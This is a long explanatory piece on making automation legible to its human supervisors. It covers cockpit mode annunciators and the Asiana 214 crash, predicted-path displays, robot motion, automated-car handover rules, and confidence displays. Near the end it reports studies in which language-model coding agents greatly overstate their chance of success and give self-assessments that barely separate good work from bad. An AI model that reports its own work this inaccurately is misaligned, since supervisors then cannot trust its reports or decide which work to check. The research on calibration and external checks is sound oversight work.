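At 500 feet above the airport, the plane had just slowed to its target speed of 137 knots, but it was still losing speed quickly and the engines were at idle. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not begin to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the plane could no longer climb away.

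The pilots could have worked out what was controlling the speed from the annunciator, but it took several steps. The left column read HOLD, which meant the autothrottle was not controlling it. The pitch column still read FLCH SPD, a mode that controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. But the autopilot was off, so that label described only what the flight director would recommend. That left speed control to the pilot, who believed the autothrottle was handling it.

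The wording made the mistake easier to make. HOLD describes what happens to the thrust levers, but the pilot needed to know what was happening to the speed, and someone in a hurry could think it meant the speed was being held. The label was accurate and visible, roughly as paragraph (i) requires, but it fell short of the FAA's request for labels that convey explicitly what the system is doing.

The NTSB's probable cause for the Asiana Flight 214 crash includes the crew's mismanagement of the descent and inadequate monitoring of airspeed. Airspeed was displayed throughout, as attitude was on China Airlines Flight 006. The NTSB also listed as a contributing factor the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. A clearer annunciator would have given the crew another chance to notice the problem, as would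 checking the airspeed.

### What pilots look at

Accident reports can't show whether such lapses are rare, so researchers have used eye tracking to find out where pilots look when nothing has gone wrong. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design of a study that Boeing ran with NASA and the University of Illinois, where Mumaw's collaborators included Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers who flew only the Boeing 747-400 in their airline jobs. They flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

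The scenario forced the pilots to manage modes. Air traffic control changed their altitudes and speeds and sent them off the programmed route, so they had to get back into the navigation modes afterwards. The researchers also altered an annunciator label twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot noticed. After the flight, they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

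The team's 2007 results showed that the pilots watched basic flight values, such as speed and altitude, much more than indications of how the automation was configured. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected by hand had engaged, and often missed automatic mode changes. Some pilots read a label without working out what it meant for the plane's behavior. The researchers attributed these lapses to low observability and to gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes.

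Twenty pilots flying one type of aircraft in a deliberately difficult scenario cannot show how often this happens on ordinary flights. But these were experienced crews in the plane they flew for a living, so unfamiliarity is a weak explanation. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker studied crews of two in 2006 and found a similar pattern. Li and colleagues report that those crews never visually verified almost 40% of mode changes. Some of those changes were probably harmless, because a pilot who has just selected a mode may feel no need to check it. Changes the automation makes itself are more worrying, because crews typically miss them, a finding Li and colleagues cite from the same study.

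### Which remedies have worked in trials

Pilots look mostly at speed, altitude and heading, so one remedy is to show the mode there. Li and colleagues tested a version of the 777 display that draws a green border around whichever of those values the automation is controlling. Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flight experience watched a recorded approach to London Gatwick on both the normal and modified displays. They had to call out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every mode change.

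The recording contained six changes to individual labels, most of them unusual for that stage of a flight. The researchers drew the borders onto the same recording, so the borders were the only difference between the two displays. People called out an average of 3.5 changes on the normal display and 4.8 with the borders. With the borders, they also spent less time on each look, and their average rating of mental demand fell from 58 to 51 out of 100.

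The test was also easy because the participants weren't flying and knew to look for mode changes. The researchers scored whether participants noticed that a label had changed, without checking whether they understood what it meant. They warn that a conspicuous border could distract pilots from other information.

The design has another weakness in a case like Asiana 214, where the warning would have been the border around the airspeed disappearing. People may be slower to notice something disappearing than something appearing, and the trial did not compare the two. It would be sensible to test adding a mark that appears when nothing is controlling the speed.

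The evidence for other redesigns is thinner. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a survey in which pilots clearly preferred annunciators that used pictograms instead of text, and some said that automatic changes were more obvious on them. The pilots were looking at still pictures, with no workload, so the survey measured only their preferences. Researchers have also moved the annunciator up beside the mode selectors, where a pilot looks while choosing a mode. In a trial with 19 people this produced smaller pupils, a sign of lower workload, but that does not show that crews miss fewer changes. Another approach is to display the predicted flight path, which shows the consequences of a mode.

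Airlines can require pilots to call out each mode change aloud. This needs no extra hardware and lets one pilot catch what the other has missed, but one of them has to notice the change first. In the Gatwick trial, participants were told to call out every change and had little else to do, yet on the normal display they still missed about two out of five. A call-out can also be wrong if the pilot reads it off the button just pressed, since the button shows only the mode requested. If the plane announced the changes itself, the call-out would not depend on a pilot noticing them, but professional pilots who discussed the idea with the green-border researchers strongly opposed it.

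Boeing focused its early effort on training. Mumaw argued in 2000 that new pilots learned how to operate the automation but not why or when to use each mode, and that they needed a "simple but complete" mental model of it. Training can help pilots of aircraft already in service, whereas a new display takes years to spread through a fleet. It does more for the pilots who read a label but did not understand its implications than for those who never looked.

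Removing modes would leave pilots with fewer labels to read and fewer rules to remember. None of the trials described here tested this, so the case for it rests on misunderstandings like those Boeing's researchers found. Each mode exists because someone wanted its function, and merging two modes may only hide their differences under one label. The more promising candidates are pairs of modes in which the same action has very different effects, as at Strasbourg. Formal analysis of the mode logic can help find these pairs before pilots encounter them.

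Of these remedies, putting the information next to the values people already watch has the best support, but the evidence comes from a small trial in easy conditions.

### Rules for any system with modes

The same problem arises wherever a setting changes what a system will do. A coding agent, for instance, might ask before editing files in one mode but not in another. The rules below draw on the aviation guidance and the failures described above, and in places they go further than regulators do.

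1. Show the mode the system is actually in, and take it from the running system. The last option the user picked in a menu is the equivalent of a switch position.
2. Describe the effect the user cares about, with its target and units. A coding agent's label should read "edits files without asking", because a name such as "fast mode" leaves the user to remember what it allows.
3. State plainly when nothing is controlling something that users expect the system to control.
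4. Put the indication beside whatever people watch while they work. For a coding agent that may be the place where the user types the next instruction.
5. Separate waiting modes from active ones by position as well as color, so that the difference survives a monochrome screen or a color-blind user.
6. When the system changes mode without a command, or as a side effect of one, show the old mode, the new mode and the reason. Keep that notice visible until someone acknowledges it, since a ten-second flash is useless to a person who was looking elsewhere.
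7. Show when a request has not taken effect, and when it conflicts with an earlier one.
8. Add an alert only where missing the change could cause serious harm, because frequent alerts teach people to ignore them.
9. Test the display on people who are busy with something else, and include mode changes that they did not ask for and have not been told to expect. Ask them afterwards what the system would have done next, since a person can notice a label without understanding it.

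## Show what the automation will do next

A pilot who sees only the current mode must work out where it will lead. *Trajectory Prediction and Alerting for Aircraft Mode and Energy State Awareness* (Shish, Kaneshige et al., 2015) describes a system that engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center built to do part of this work. It calculates the path the plane will fly if nobody intervenes, taking into account when modes change, and draws that path on the cockpit displays.

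### Why a display of the present leaves people late

Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes an eye-tracking study of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots in which researchers put the plane into VNAV ALT mode during cruise. In this mode, the plane does not begin its programmed descent. Four pilots made sure the plane was in the right mode before the descent point. Nine of the other sixteen looked at the VNAV ALT label but did not change the mode. Many of the pilots whose plane failed to descend were surprised.

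These pilots may have misread the label or not known what the mode does. Either way, their first warning was the plane's failure to descend, and by then they were late to descend. A line running level past the descent point would have shown the problem earlier, without requiring them to remember how VNAV ALT works.

Slow changes are also hard to see on a display that shows only the current value. The Asiana crew had failed to realize that the automation was no longer controlling their speed. In a later NASA experiment with 13 airline crews, white X marks appeared around the speed scale whenever this happened. *Regarding Pilot Usage of Display Technologies for Improving Awareness*, by Daniels, Ferguson and colleagues, describes a run in which the autothrottle disconnected without a sound. Nobody acknowledged the problem for 49 seconds, while the speed fell from 225 to 200 knots, although the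 eye tracker showed that the pilot flying had looked at the marks. The speed was dropping by about half a knot per second, and that pilot's longest look at the display lasted about three seconds. The number changes by only a knot or two in that time, so the pilot has to remember the speed from an earlier look to notice the drop.

### Trend vectors

A trend vector makes that comparison for the pilot. It is an arrow on the instrument, running from the present value to the value expected after a fixed time if the present rate of change continues:

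predicted value = present value + rate of change × look-ahead time

If a plane is flying at 140 knots and losing 1 knot per second, an arrow showing its predicted speed in ten seconds ends at 130 knots. Suppose the target is 137 knots. The present speed is 3 knots too fast and gives the pilot no reason to act, but the arrow already ends 7 knots below the target.

Wickens and Morphew (1997), in *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, ran a controlled test of straight-line prediction. Eighteen pilots flew short encounters with one other aircraft on a simple simulator, trying to keep it out of a zone extending 3 miles horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically. All three displays drew a line to where the pilot's own plane would be in 45 seconds. The second added the same line for the other aircraft, and the third also marked where and when the two would pass closest. Every pilot used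 all three displays. While flying, they also had to spot faint marks at the top of the screen that were visible only when looked at directly, a task that stood in for looking out of the window.

Both additions reduced predicted and actual intrusions into the zone, and pilots rated their workload lower. Pilots spotted the marks about equally well with every display, so the extra lines did not seem to keep them looking at the traffic. The lower workload was not guaranteed, since Wickens and a colleague had earlier found that predictive displays could improve performance and still raise workload. However, the pilots averaged only 341 flight hours, and they were expecting conflicts because nine in ten encounters contained one.

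### Predicted paths, and when a straight line misleads

Airliners' map displays have long shown the programmed route from above, as a magenta line. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State* that computers began managing climbs and descents on the Boeing 757 and 767 in 1982, but a side view of the path, called a vertical situation display, became an option on the 737 only in 2003. On this display, a white line extends from the plane at its current angle of climb or descent. Like a trend vector, the line assumes the current angle will continue, so it mispredicts the path when the angle is about to change.

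Etherington and colleagues give an example from an arrival into New York. The flight management system plans a steep descent at 290 knots, followed by a shallower stretch in which the plane slows to 250 knots before a waypoint it must cross at 11,000 feet. An air traffic controller then asks the crew to slow down first. The plane flies the shallow stretch before the steep one and still reaches the waypoint at about the right height.

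The table below illustrates this with invented round numbers. The plane starts at 19,000 feet, 30 nautical miles from the waypoint. It loses 100 feet per mile over the 10 miles where it is slowing down and 350 feet per mile over the other 20.

| Miles flown | Planned height (feet) | Actual height (feet) | Height at the waypoint if the present slope continued (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17,250 | 18,500 | 16,000 |
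| 10, just before the steep part | 15,500 | 18,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 14,500 | 11,000 |
| 30 | 11,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

After 10 miles the plane is 2,500 feet above the plan, and the white line shows it crossing 5,000 feet too high. A pilot who believes the line will extend the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, and waste fuel correcting an error that would have gone away on its own.

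The NASA system avoids this by simulating the automation along with the plane. Schuet outlines the calculation in *Emerging Technologies for Airplane State Awareness and Prediction*. It starts from the plane's present state, its modes and targets, and the flight plan. It then predicts the bank, descent angle and thrust the automation would command, and how the plane would respond given limits on how fast each can change. The simulation runs faster than real time and covers the next five minutes. The displays show the result as a green line beside the magenta one.

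The calculation needs the automation's settings because a plane's current motion does not determine its future path. Two planes may be descending through 12,000 feet at the same speed and angle, one set to level off at 11,000 feet and the other at 6,000. Their trend vectors are identical, but a minute later they could be thousands of feet apart. Using the settings also gives an earlier warning. At Strasbourg, the white line would have steepened only as the plane did, whereas a model-based line could have shown a slope nearly four times as steep as intended as soon as the crew entered the setting.

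### Upcoming modes and intended actions

A circle on the green line marks each place where a mode will change and is labeled with the new mode. The flight mode annunciator already lists armed modes but does not show when they will engage. One pilot in the New York study valued knowing "what mode will happen when". The cockpit display already had similar circles for speed and flap changes that the flight management system is due to command. These circles forecast actions as well as settings.

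### What the simulator trials found

In the first trial, at Ames in 2014, ten airline crews made 80 flights through difficult descents. Half the crews began with conventional displays and half with the new ones. The new displays showed the predicted path, recalculated limits on safe speed, and alerts 45 and then 10 seconds before an expected problem. In a scenario with ice on the wings, crews stayed further from a stall with the new displays, probably because of the recalculated limits. Nobody tested the predicted path alone. *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness* describes the study as exploratory and unable to support strong statistical conclusions. Shish and colleagues claim only that the displays could improve awareness of what the automation is doing and will do.

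A second trial, at NASA's Langley Research Center, assessed each addition separately. Eleven crews made more than 220 flights, and on 18 occasions a crew flew the same scenario with and without the predicted path. Evans, Young and colleagues, in *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies*, found that pilots rated their own awareness higher and their own workload slightly lower with the path. The pilot flying rated the automation and its information as more complex with the path, and the pilot monitoring rated them as less complex. But alerts about future energy problems, such as arriving too high and too fast, raised the flying pilot's workload, and pilots complained of too many false indications to judge whether the alerts were useful.

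Etherington and colleagues observed ten crews who were told to slow down early on a flight from Washington to New York. Without the predicted path, every pilot extended the speed brakes until the plane was back on the magenta line. When the predicted path was shown, pilots could see that they would meet the restriction anyway. Letting the automation continue saved 500 pounds of fuel over a descent of 8,000 feet.

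This result is weaker because the researchers had trained the pilots with a video of the same arrival and the same instruction. When the workload rose, many pilots quickly forgot about the display and went back to the speed brakes. Etherington and colleagues expect that more training and daily use would help, which is plausible but untested. The pilots rated the display's acceptability above 6 out of 7, even though many of them stopped using it when they were busy.

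### Motion that shows a robot's goal

Someone working beside a robot arm may have no screen to consult and must infer what it will do next from its movement. The roboticists Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer expects from a robot whose goal they already know. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently from the first part of the movement. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that ordinary planning software produces short, efficient paths, which are predictable but can leave the goal unclear until late in the movement.

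Their model assumes that the observer expects robots to avoid detours. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) reproduces the formula. With path length as the cost, the probability that the robot is heading for goal G is proportional to exp(−d), where d is how much longer its total path would be if it went on to G from its present position than if it had gone there directly from the start. A path's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with early moments weighted more heavily.

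Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of a robot's hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, and each 10 cm of path adds one unit of penalty. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. If it moves straight towards that cup, an observer who initially thinks both cups equally likely would give the right-hand cup a probability of 69% after the first 10 cm. If the robot first moves 10 cm directly to the right, the probability is 77%. The exaggerated path is about 9% longer, and it would look odd to someone who already knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

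Some evidence supports exaggeration. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) cites a study in which people and a robot worked together more fluidly when the robot's motion was legible than when it was only predictable. Other studies have found gains in perceived safety, comfort and trust. But the right amount of exaggeration depends on the surroundings, since a robot with only one possible goal has no need to exaggerate. It also depends on where the observer stands, because a sideways movement that is obvious from the front can be invisible from the side. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes a method that accounts for this by projecting the path and the possible goals onto the observer's view before calculating legibility.

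A robot can also signal its next move with lights, gaze or a path drawn in augmented reality, which overlays graphics on what the person sees. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) cites a review by Pascher and colleagues that catalogues all of these. With a drawn path, the person doesn't have to infer where the robot will go and can see a turn before the robot begins it. But they have to be looking at the path, as with the cockpit display. If the robot signals by moving its arm, a nearby person is probably already looking at the arm.

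### Choosing how far ahead to look

The look-ahead times in these displays are ten seconds for speed, 45 seconds for traffic and five minutes for a flight path. The minimum look-ahead time is the time a person needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and act, plus the time the machine takes to respond.

Prediction error limits how far ahead a display can usefully look. In a straight-line prediction, an error in the measured rate of change causes a prediction error that grows in proportion to the look-ahead time. A gust that briefly alters the rate by half a knot per second moves the tip of a ten-second arrow by 5 knots and the tip of a one-minute arrow by 30. A model-based prediction can reach further, but it depends on assumptions about wind. If the wind along the route is 10 knots stronger than the system assumes, the plane's predicted position will be off by about 0.8 nautical miles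 after five minutes and 3.3 after twenty. NASA limited its predictions to five minutes for this reason.

A five-minute forecast can still be too short. At a ground speed of 300 knots, the plane in the table would cover 25 miles in that time, so at the start of the descent the green line would end 5 miles before the waypoint and 1,250 feet above the plan. The pilot would see the path converging on the plan, but not whether it gets there by the waypoint. Etherington and colleagues suggest extending the line to the next restricted waypoint when conditions are changing significantly. Designers of other systems could likewise end the forecast at the person's next decision.

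Uncertainty is harder to draw. A line of constant thickness makes a prediction five minutes ahead look as certain as one a minute ahead. A band that widens with time shows the uncertainty growing but covers more of the display. A simpler alternative is to end the line where the error would exceed what the decision can tolerate. The NASA line also assumes that the flaps and landing gear stay as they are, though crews extend both before landing. Pilots therefore need to know that it shows what will happen if they do nothing.

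Pilots in the New York study found the display fairly uncluttered. Captains gave it a median of 6, and first officers 6.25, on a scale where 7 meant "not at all cluttered". Pilots still wanted the text removed from the view from above, leaving only the path. One saw no reason to label both altitude capture and altitude hold. The annunciator needs both labels, but one is probably enough for a forecast of where the plane will level off.

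### When people cannot rely on the forecast

People may trust a path the system will not follow. The magenta line is the easiest to misread, since it shows the plan even when the current mode will not carry it out. The VNAV ALT pilots had a programmed descent in front of them that the autopilot was not going to fly. Adding the green line puts three paths on one display, and pilots at Langley asked for a clearer distinction between the green and the white. The same risk arises in an automated car whose screen shows a planned lane change that a separate braking system can cancel. The line people are most likely to rely on should come from the software that has final control over the machine's movement.

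The forecast can also change too often to use. A robot moving through a crowd may recalculate its path several times a second, and bystanders can learn little about where to step from a line that jumps each time. Smoothing the line delays warning of unwelcome changes. A designer can instead mark the part of the path that the robot is committed to and leave the rest faint or undrawn. But when a person changes a setting, the forecast should update at once, as NASA's does, because the person is checking whether the change did what they wanted.

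## Show where the automation stops being reliable

A forecast of an agent's next actions assumes that the agent can carry them out, so people also need to know when it can't. An operating envelope is the set of conditions within which an automated system is designed to work. Engineers of automated cars call it the operational design domain. Designers have to state the envelope in advance and build the system to show people when it is near the edge and to transfer control while they still have time to act.

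### Write limits that someone can check

In a working draft for urban shuttles, the European Commission (2021) said a description of the domain might include the area of operation, the limits of the sensors, and whether the vehicle handles crossings by itself or needs a person's approval. For weather, it might include the shortest visibility in fog, the heaviest rain "according to an official definition", the deepest water the vehicle may drive through, and ranges of brightness and temperature.

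A rain limit in millimeters per hour is a good model because an instrument can check it, whereas "not in heavy rain" leaves each driver to decide what counts as heavy. The vehicle also has to be able to detect the limit in time. The table below gives invented limits for a system that keeps a car in its lane on a motorway.

| Condition | Limit | How the car checks | Earliest likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
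| Road | Motorway with a central barrier | Map and position | Minutes before the motorway ends |
| Visibility | At least 150 meters | Cameras | Seconds before a fog bank |
| Rain | At most 10 mm per hour | Rain sensor | Only once the rain is falling |
| Roadworks | None | Map, updated daily | None, if the work began this morning |

The car can cross the limit in the last row without detecting it, even though that limit would look fine in a manual. The designer has to find another way to detect roadworks or build a system that can cope with them. Limits can also combine badly. Rain and darkness may each be acceptable, but nobody may have tested them together, so a specification should include the combinations that matter.

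While the car is driving itself, the display only needs to show the limit the automation will reach first and the reason, such as "fog ahead, visibility falling". A driver who knows the reason can look at the right thing before taking over.

### Transition demands

A transition demand is an automated car's request that the driver take back control. *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways while the driver does something else. According to a UNECE amendment, a system that issues a transition demand must also suspend any built-in display the driver is using for other activities, such as watching a film, and that interruption is hard to miss.

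The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk maneuver, which brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds before starting this maneuver, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. For an event the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unforeseen event, it issues the demand when it detects the event.

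According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, Regulation 157 originally applied up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 167 meters in ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop if it brakes at 4 meters per second squared, so the takeover demand must begin about 200 meters before the edge. At 130 km/h, the same calculation gives 361 meters plus 163, or about 524. Cameras that detect a fog bank 250 meters ahead give enough room at the lower speed but less than half of what is needed at the higher one. So the car must either slow down early or be able to drive some way past the limit its makers declare.

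Many drivers can resume control of an automated car within ten seconds, but some take longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when prompted, with no emergency on the road. Each drove both with and without something to read, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

| Time to take over | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
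|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds (fastest) | 32 m | 69 m |
| 10 seconds (regulation) | 167 m | 361 m |
| 25.7 seconds (slowest) | 428 m | 928 m |

Drivers tend to respond faster when they can see a hazard, so the slowest times probably overstate the delay in an emergency. But a driver with both hands on the wheel may not yet understand the traffic. If a designer plans for the average driver, the slowest drivers will not take over in time and the car will perform a minimum risk maneuver, which can create a new hazard by leaving the car stopped in a motorway lane.

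### International rules in 2026

Vehicles with no driver have nobody to receive a transition demand, so they need different rules. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international regulation for them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and make a safety case, which is a documented argument that the driving system is safe enough.

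The forum adopted two instruments. The first, number 185, covers vehicles including cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The second is a parallel Global Technical Regulation, whose proposal calls for virtual, track and road tests, and for monitoring after vehicles go into service, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the motoring federation FIA, welcomes both as the start of an evolving framework rather than a final judgment on the technology.

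A regulation takes effect some time after it is adopted. Regulation 157 dates from 24 June 2020 and took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*, which lists 57 parties to it. At the same pace, the new regulation would take effect in early 2027. Regulation 157 remains the one to consult for cars that hand control back to a driver, but its text is still changing, and amendments to it were on the agenda of the same June session, according to a Council of the EU paper.

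### Abrupt handover

A transition demand works only if the system recognizes its operating limits before reaching them. Automation that compensates for a growing problem can hide how close those limits are, as the autopilot on Flight 006 silently did. When the automation reaches them, a person has to take over a situation that is already close to failure.

Suppose a tire is losing air and pulling a car to the right. The lane-keeping system can apply at most 3 newton-meters of torque to the steering wheel, and the torque it needs grows by 0.1 newton-meters every second. The system keeps the car in the middle of its lane for 30 seconds, then reaches its limit, and the car drifts right. A driver watching only the car's position in the lane would see no sign of trouble until that moment.

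The repair is to show the effort and the remaining margin. After ten seconds the system is using a third of its strength to hold the car straight on a straight road, which would make most drivers wonder why. The time left is easy to estimate:

time to limit = (maximum effort − present effort) ÷ rate of increase

After 20 seconds, the automation has (3 − 2) ÷ 0.1, or ten seconds, left before it reaches maximum effort, so a system designed to give the driver ten seconds must warn then. An alarm set at 90% of maximum effort would sound seven seconds later, with three seconds left. If the tire lost air three times as fast, the same alarm would leave one second. Fixed thresholds are a problem because the time they leave the driver depends on how fast the effort is rising.

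A gust of wind can distort the estimate, just as it can distort a trend vector, so an alert should wait until the trend has lasted a few seconds.

A driver who takes the wheel after 20 seconds must immediately supply 2 newton-meters of torque to the left. If the system lets go all at once, the car swerves towards the soft tire. The system should show which way it has been pulling and reduce its own torque as the driver's increases. Envelope protection in airliners gives the automation more authority, since it can override a pilot's commands near the limit.

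### A flight planner that treated forecasts as facts

When automation has to work harder near its limits, that effort is a useful warning. Advisory software may give no such warning, because it produces a bad recommendation as easily as a good one. Researchers call such software brittle when it performs poorly in situations its designers did not provide for. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, notes that the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision.

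Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) compared three versions of a flight-planning tool in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each rerouted flights around bad weather in the same four cases. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Ten more could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and precipitation. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

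In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio met scattered thunderstorms. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, and with its default settings it recommended an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. One of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, as did three of the ten who could request suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically.

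Smith, McCoy and colleagues described this as "four times as many pilots" accepting a poor plan in an earlier NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. The ratio compares four people with one. If the five poor choices in those two groups had been split at random between them, the automatic group would have had four or more about 15% of the time.

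The first case gives firmer evidence that suggestions change how pilots think. Nine of ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the suggested path close to a storm, while only two of the ten who sketched their own routes did. Six sketchers stayed further away. Drawing a route one leg at a time made them zoom in on the point where the path ran close to the storm and ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and saw nothing wrong with it. Both routes were reasonable that time, so the case shows that suggestions changed the pilots' thinking but not that they made flights less safe.

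Layton and colleagues reject "overreliance" as an explanation. In the Texas case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketchers. Several drew a western route and rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end. They took the eastern one because they saw no other option, without asking how reliable its forecast was. One later said he preferred the western route.

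Taking the computer's suggestions away causes problems too. In the second case, four sketchers flew south around a storm, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them, or warn when a route passes close to a developing problem, but they did not test either idea. They also say they had not foreseen the effect of forecast uncertainty in their own first case, which suggests that designers may not be able to list all of a tool's limits in advance.

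### Confidence that changes with the case

A pilot would know when to be skeptical if each recommendation came with a warning. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Following wrong advice is dangerous because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite recoveries.

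Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its confidence. Slides from NDIA, a US defense industry association, describe the display as showing the aid's current confidence and its recent history. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

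A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time overall can't tell whether it is wrong in a particular case. The reversals suggest that the pilots used the display to reconsider the advice, rather than simply trusting the aid less.

The benefit does not carry over to every task. In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) studied people choosing a prescription drug plan with a computer's help. Displaying the computer's confidence improved neither trust nor performance compared with no display. Price suggests that whether such a display helps may depend on the task, and notes that earlier studies lacked a group with no confidence information. Comparing many plans may leave people too little attention for another number. Instructor pilots could also see within seconds whether a recovery was working, whereas people choosing insurance have to wait much longer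 to learn whether they chose well.

The NDIA slides also include a contrary guideline from Okamura and Yamada's 2020 work, which is to show a cue only when a person's trust clearly needs correcting. This takes less of the person's attention, but the system then has to estimate the person's trust as well as its own ability.

### What a language model can know about its own limits

All of these displays depend on a calibrated confidence figure, meaning that tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed about 70% of the time. The figure also has to be generally higher for tasks that succeed than for tasks that fail. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and reports 35% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a supervisor choose which work to check.

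Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both properties on 100 programming tasks with three models from late 2025. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points in the work.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after the work |
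|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a falling estimate was not a useful sign that the work was going wrong. The final reviews were little better at telling the two apart. Given one success and one failure, a reviewer scored the success higher between 51% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kaddour and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that found overconfidence in every model it tested on coding tasks.

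Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped, though it raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. For Claude, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.37 to 0.24, and the reviewer got better at telling good work from bad, though not by a statistically significant amount. For GPT, confidence dropped almost equally on good and bad work, so the reviewer was no better at finding failures. The reviewers could read the code but not run tests, and an agent that can run tests has better evidence. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

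Long tasks make self-assessment harder. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the task, it has a 36% chance of finishing 50 steps. It could accurately estimate its reliability on each step and still badly misjudge its chance of completing the task. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so their chance of finishing is higher than this calculation suggests, and harder to work out.

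Training can improve an agent's estimate of whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to report, at each step, the probability that the whole task would succeed. The reward was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent with a 30% chance of success gets an average reward of 0.79 for reporting 30% and 0.43 for reporting 90%, so accurate reports get the highest average reward. In a simulated household, training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

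The trained agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. Its confidence would therefore help a person decide which tasks to delegate, but gives little guidance on when to step in. Part of the confidence signal was also trivial, since on recorded runs in two of the three test environments, a score based only on how many steps the agent had taken and how much it had written predicted success at least as well.

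Another approach is to estimate confidence without relying on the model's own statement of it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a method that uses signals from the agent's whole run, such as how uncertain its word choices were in the early steps and how that uncertainty changed.

These are all limits that the system detects itself, while an operational design domain is a declared limit. A declared limit does not depend on the system's judgment, and an outside assessor can check it, but it covers only what someone thought to write down. Self-detection can in principle catch conditions nobody anticipated, but the flaw that causes a failure may also keep the system from detecting it. A confidence display that also treated the forecast as certain would not have helped the flight planner.

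The designer of a language-model agent can list the kinds and lengths of task people have tested it on, and have separate software check whether a job falls within those bounds. The same software can watch for signs of trouble that do not depend on the model's opinion, such as the same test failing three times. Low confidence from the agent can then trigger extra checks, such as stopping to ask a question, but the measurements above give no good reason to skip a check because the agent is confident. Even the extra checks need tuning, because Claude's average estimate three quarters of the way through its work was 17%, so a rule that paused every run below 30% would have interrupted both good and bad work.

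## Let people redirect the automation without taking over

People who can see that an agent is nearing its limits also need a way to act on what they see. Directability lets them redirect the agent, so they do not have to choose between accepting everything it does and switching it off to do the whole job by hand.

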